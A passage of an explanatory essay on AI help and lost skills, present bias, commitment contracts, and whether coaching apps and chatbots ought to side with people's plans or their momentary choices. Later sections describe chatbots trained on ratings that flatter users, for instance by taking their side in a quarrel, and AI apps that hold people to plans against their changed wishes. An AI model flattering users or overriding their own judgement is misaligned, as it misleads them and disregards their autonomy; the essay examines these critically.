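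With the paper's default values, skill ranges from 0 to 1 and the AI's skill is 0.5. For a learner who also starts at 0.5, the outcome depends on whether she initially delegates more or less than one-third of her tasks. If she delegates 30 per cent, she gets enough practice to improve, so she overtakes the AI, delegates less and eventually reaches full skill. If she delegates 40 per cent, her skill falls below the AI's, which leads her to delegate more and practise less until she delegates everything and has no skill left.

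If each learner delegated a fixed share of tasks, the small difference between them would lead to only a small difference in skill. Their skills end up far apart because they adjust how much they delegate. A better AI makes losing skill more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the dividing line for these two learners is at most one-ninth, so both lose their skill. But a learner who delegates everything performs as well as the AI, so a better AI also reduces the harm from losing skill.

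The extreme outcomes occur because the equations let delegation keep rising or falling as long as there is any difference in performance. Huang and Vishnoi say they want to describe the general pattern and have not fitted the model to data. Two other models also produce a split between workers. In Aouad and colleagues' model, skilled workers can spot the AI's mistakes and put in effort when needed, while unskilled workers trust it and stop learning. In Caosun and Aral's model, experienced workers can reach their full potential while novices lose their skill entirely.

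### After the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens when AI help stops. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and it gave the answer if they asked. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on getting them right. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

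| Last three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak students with AI could pass this test by asking for the answers. As a result, the researchers removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. The second experiment used a pretest without AI instead. The difference in solving shrank to six points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. For reading, both differences were significant.

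How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. People who mainly asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who never had access. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. The two groups did similarly on the pretest, though its three easy problems might not have revealed such a difference.

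These experiments provide almost no evidence about discounting, because no reward came later and the researchers did not measure anyone's patience. People may skip problems because the effort has become more unpleasant. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people feel that working alone takes longer than it should. In the notation used here, AI help would then raise *c*, which most of the models above treat as fixed. Alternatively, people may misjudge the effort because they have had little chance to find out what they can do. The researchers suggest this too, but they did not ask participants how hard they expected the problems to be.

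In each experiment, the gap between the groups in skipping problems was only about half the size of the gap in solving them, so people who had used AI also seem to have made more mistakes on the problems they tried. The simplest explanation is that they missed out on practice. The other group had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. If that is right, the AI users failed to gain a skill in those 15 minutes rather than lost one they already had.

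A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by paying some people well for each correct answer. The money should close much of the gap if people had skipped problems to avoid effort, but it would do little if they no longer knew how to solve them. Experimenters could also ask everyone beforehand how long a problem would take, which would show whether AI users overestimate the effort.

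Other studies support the missed-practice explanation. Aouad and colleagues describe a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a later test. Developers who asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand retained more of what they learned than those who delegated the work to it. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after they lost access to the AI, but Caosun and Aral cite a study by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less 45 days later.

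Evidence that people lose skills they already have is scarcer. Catrinescu reports a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The doctors may have become worse at recognising growths, or they may have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

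## Whether the short-sighted choice is a mistake

A student who asks an AI for the answers to her fraction problems may have decided that morning to work them out herself. An AI that gives her only hints follows her plan, and one that gives the answers follows her request. The coaching apps described earlier side with the plan. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. People choose differently about the same act depending on how far away it is.
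2. When their choices differ, the one they make from a distance is the better guide to their good.
3. An AI that serves a person should therefore follow the distant choice.

The effort experiments bear only on the first step. They measured how people's choices change, not which choice leaves them better off.

### The same act at two distances

A patient might plan on Monday to exercise on Wednesday, then skip the session because her shoulder swells up on Tuesday night. Her two choices don't conflict, because she would have planned to skip it if she had known on Monday about the swelling. An unexpected visitor or a bad night's sleep could be an equally reasonable cause for changing her mind.

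Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating such cases by imagining that somebody else makes the decision for her. Her shoulder would be just as swollen if her physiotherapist decided, so the swelling is part of what she is choosing. How close she is to the session when she decides is only part of how the choice is made. The argument depends on changes of mind that come from the timing of the decision alone, and an app that records only plans and skipped sessions can't distinguish them from other changes of mind.

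### Which choice to trust

Economists who use β and δ often judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which discounts by δ alone, as if β were 1. In the earlier exercise example, with an effort cost of 9, a benefit of 10 and a β of 0.8, the patient skipped a session that was worth −1 to her on the evening itself. By the long-run criterion, the session was worth 1, so skipping it was a mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't justify this verdict. One observer may say that she lost her self-control that evening, and another that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Her choices fit both accounts. Asking her in advance which choice should count doesn't help, because her answer is one more choice made from a distance. Counting how often she favours each option doesn't settle it either. She favours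 Wednesday's session on every day before Wednesday, but many of the decisions people face are about what to do now.

Bernheim and Rangel's own criterion is more cautious. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. When the benefit comes the day after the session, the patient would choose to exercise at every date if it were above 11.25, and at no date if it were below 9. Between those values her choices conflict, so the criterion cannot determine whether she should have done the session with a benefit of 10. This undecided range widens as rewards move further into the future. Bernheim and Rangel warn that with short time steps and a β of 0.95, the criterion may help with everyday procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

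Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to discard choices that rest on misunderstood information. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel count such a choice as a mistake if it contradicts what the person chooses under better conditions. The visitors are wrong about what their options are. Present bias by itself is not a mistake in this sense, because it affects how people weigh their options.

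They also offer some support for the long-run view. If an analyst counts only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, the best plan is the one the person would choose at the start. This is close to the long-run criterion when the first period is short. But the start is special because people cannot make choices about the past, so no experiment can show how they would later weigh it.

A plan can also be too strict. Suppose a woman has no present bias but underestimates effort when it is days away. She expects the effort of an exercise session to be 9, but on the day it is 11. Since the benefit is 10, she plans to exercise and then skips, like the present-biased patient. Skipping is the right choice for her, and an AI that held her to the plan would leave her 1 worse off each time.

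An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen shows that choices made in advance also depend on the chooser's state at the time. Workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The delivery time made no difference to this pattern. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the result doesn't show which snack was the better choice. Someone who has just eaten may be bad at imagining hunger.

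Many behavioural economists try to get round this by reconstructing what a person would want with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists or would choose consistently. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that the approach doesn't need an inner agent if rationality is taken to concern the structure of a person's preferences rather than how she reasons. That may answer the objection about psychology, but if that structure is only a matter of consistency, it does not settle the patient's case, because she could become consistent either by doing the exercises or by no longer planning to.

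### Three people who break the same plan

For one evening, a smoker plans not to smoke, a student plans to study and a patient plans to exercise. Each expects keeping to the plan to have a cost of 9 and a benefit of 10. All three give up when the evening comes.

| Person | Expected cost | Cost on the evening | β | Effect of giving up, by the long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who wants to quit | 9 | 9 | 0.8 | 1 worse off |
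| Student whose friends invite her out | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 better off |
| Patient whose exercises hurt more than she expected | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 better off |

A program that assumes the cost stayed at 9 will infer that all three have a β below 0.9. It will then try to keep all three to their plans, which helps only the smoker.

The smoker's case is also the strongest for reasons unrelated to β. Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when cues associated with the substance are present. They therefore discard choices made around those cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as a decision to commit in advance. This reasoning depends on evidence about how the smoker came to choose, so it does not carry over to every choice that favours the present.

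The student enjoys her evening and doesn't regret it. In *Nudge*, the book that popularised small changes to how people encounter their options, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that these changes should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings in this phrase. It can refer to what people would judge if they were fully informed and had complete self-control, or to a judgement they actually hold, even while acting against it. Thaler's dinner guests held the second kind of judgement when they thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashews that they couldn't stop eating. The student might likewise thank an AI for muting her friends' messages. If she wouldn't, only the hypothetical meaning is left, and an AI that relies on it replaces her judgement with its designer's.

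People who know the expert advice and don't follow it don't necessarily think they are making a mistake. Sugden imagines an overweight cafeteria customer, Jane, who knows what dieticians recommend but usually chooses the cake. He suggests that one would have to ask Jane for her reasons to find out whether she thinks she is making a mistake.

Regret is some evidence that a choice was a mistake, but it also depends on timing. On the morning after a skipped session, the pain of exercising would already be over and the benefit still to come, so even a patient who was right to skip may wish she had exercised. The student may change her mind about her evening when she sees the exam paper.

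Nofshin and colleagues call a person's decision problem "maladapted" if its solution does not lead to her stated goal. This definition covers both a patient who skips physiotherapy because she neglects the future and one who skips it because she finds the workout extremely unpleasant. Grouping them together is a problem because the second patient's avoidance of pain isn't a fault in her reasoning. Gentler exercises would help her, whereas a penalty for skipping would make her choose between the pain and the penalty.

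An app could ask her again after the first week whether she wants to do the exercises, once she knows what they feel like. If she no longer does, what she learned that week probably changed her mind. If she still wants to do them but keeps skipping them, present bias becomes more likely, although she may be forgetting between sessions how much they hurt.

### What people choose when offered commitment

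An AI wouldn't need to guess who wants help with self-control if those people asked for it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether they do with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they came to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who expects to follow her plans has no reason to accept the condition, since it can only lose her money. Yet 64 per cent accepted it when it required at least 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12 and 32 per cent when it required 16.

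Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on the condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Present bias about exercise gives nobody a reason to want such a contract. Researchers often treat demand for contracts to go more often as evidence that people know about their present bias, and this result weakens that evidence. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. They checked that people had not confused the two offers. They attribute the overlap to many people misjudging what such contracts are worth, and say that social pressure may also play a part.

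Making people more aware of their bias even reduced demand for the contracts to visit the gym more often. Some members saw a record of their past visits and learned that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will visit. On average, this lowered their estimated belief about their own future β from 0.86 to 0.78. Someone who realises she often skips the gym also realises she may lose the $80, so people may refuse a contract because they are aware of their bias.

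Another measure in the same study is more consistent with members being aware of their bias. If a member expects to visit eight times, an extra $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up more than $8 to get it, she must also value the push to go. By this measure, members valued a change in their own behaviour at between $1.78 and $3.00 per extra visit, and they valued it more when given information about their past visits. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average β was 0.55 and that members on average believed theirs was 0.84, so members seem to have been aware of part of their bias. Whether someone took a contract was largely unrelated to either their β or their belief about it.

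Members whom the researchers assigned to the 12-visit condition made 3.5 more visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts ended up worse off, by an average of $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Many missed the target and lost the money, while others put off their visits and then crammed in too many at the end. These estimates count the harm of present bias from the long-run point of view, so the contracts left people worse off even by the standard that favours plans. The researchers calculate that a simple payment for each visit, offered to everyone, would do better, because the contracts were poorly targeted at the people who needed encouragement.

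The problem isn't confined to gym contracts, though they may be unusually badly designed. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that offered people on low incomes a savings account with regular instalments. Savers chose their own plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan. An app that lets a patient set her own fine for skipping could have similar problems.

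### Systems that side with the moment

Most online platforms treat the short-sighted choice as what the user wants, without necessarily having decided to, because the behaviour they record consists of choices made in the moment. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

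The model gives a user two sides. The reflective side decides whether to visit a platform and wants to stop when the content no longer interests her. The impulsive side sometimes makes her continue to the next item anyway. Suppose each item is worth 2 to her while she is interested, the time it takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere, and after each item there is an 80 per cent chance that she is still interested. On average she wants five items, which leaves her 5 × (2 − 1) = 5 better off. If *m* is the chance that, after any item, the impulsive side makes her watch the next one whether or not she is still interested, she watches another *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average after losing interest, and loses 1 on each.

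| *m* | Items per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because she stays away | 0 |

As a platform raises *m*, her visits grow longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *m* changes, the longest visits leave her with no net benefit. The platform could also have got her to watch ten items by improving its content. If the chance of staying interested rose to 90 per cent and *m* were zero, she would again watch ten items but be 10 better off. The length of her visits doesn't distinguish the two cases, so even a platform run only to make its users happy can make the wrong changes.

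The user in this model predicts her own impulses correctly, which protects her from losing on average. A naive user would keep visiting when *m* is 0.9, watch 14 items and lose 4 each time. But Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. They assume that the pleasure of the extra items adds nothing to her welfare, so the model isn't evidence that the student who spent a happy evening watching videos was wrong to do so.

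In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of chatbots, which developers train partly on people's ratings of individual replies. "Myopia" here describes the training, which takes little account of what happens after the rating. A chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel may get a good rating but leave her less willing to make up, and one that does her work may weaken her skills. Denton and colleagues also warn against using long-term retention instead, as designers of recommendation systems have done, because people can keep returning to something that harms them.

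Their paper reviews other research and does not measure how much of the harm comes from training on ratings. They admit that effects over months are hard to trace to particular replies. They don't want to replace users' immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare, and they accept that any training for long-term good raises the problem of paternalism. A chatbot trained on what users say in advance that they want would have all the same problems as the over-strict planner.

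### Permission to take the plan's side

Even if the plan is better for the patient, an AI needs some right to act on it after she has changed her mind. Sugden uses a definition written for governments, in which paternalism means intervening to correct a person's failure of judgement for her own good. One defence of an app is that she asked for its help. But she consented in advance, so treating her consent as final assumes that choices made in advance deserve more weight, which is the point in dispute. If she can cancel at any moment, however, the app can't hold her to the plan. One compromise is to let her cancel whenever she likes, with effect from the next day, or immediately if she is in pain.

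Nofshin and colleagues say their planner should be used only to help people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal or manipulate them. This rules out nudging Jane towards fruit if she has no wish to eat differently. It also rules out what the manager Alice did in the earlier example. The evaluation was her goal rather than the engineer's, and she rearranged his options so that he ended up doing it, though he would have refused at the start.

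The condition seems necessary, but it doesn't account for how much the goal is worth to the person. A patient can want a healed shoulder and still reasonably decide that it isn't worth eight weeks of pain. In the simulations, the AI lost no points for the effort people made to reach their goal. An AI with that objective would push the patient to continue however much the exercises hurt, as long as its help worked and the penalty for helping was small enough. Counting the patient's effort cost in the AI's objective would be a simple improvement.

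Some lawyers and computer scientists would impose a fiduciary duty on the AI's operator instead. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, owes loyalty and care to the people who depend on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain how to build a system that meets these duties. The designer identifies whom the system serves and what their best interests are, then designs the system to act in those interests. The European Union's Data Governance Act already applies this kind of duty to data intermediaries, such as services that manage people's consent to the use of their data. Benthall and Shekman argue that consent alone protects people poorly, because most never read what they agree to, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to get them to agree to things they don't understand.

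A duty of loyalty would forbid an app from keeping a user watching to earn advertising revenue. It would not have corrected the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which was loyal to its users but misread what they wanted. Trust law deals with this problem for investments by holding trustees to the prudent investor rule, an expert standard that draws on modern portfolio theory. There is no comparable standard for how many evenings a student should spend studying.

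When an AI can't tell what is good for someone, it can also leave her alone. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes this for apps that suggest places to go. Under one of its rules, the app recommends a trip only if the chance that it will be worth the travel is above a threshold. The rule was tested on simulated travellers, but it would also suit a coaching app. If the app estimates that a user is equally likely to resemble the smoker, the student or the patient, pressing her to keep to her plan has a one in three chance of doing her good. With a threshold of one half, the app should say nothing or ask her whether the exercises hurt.
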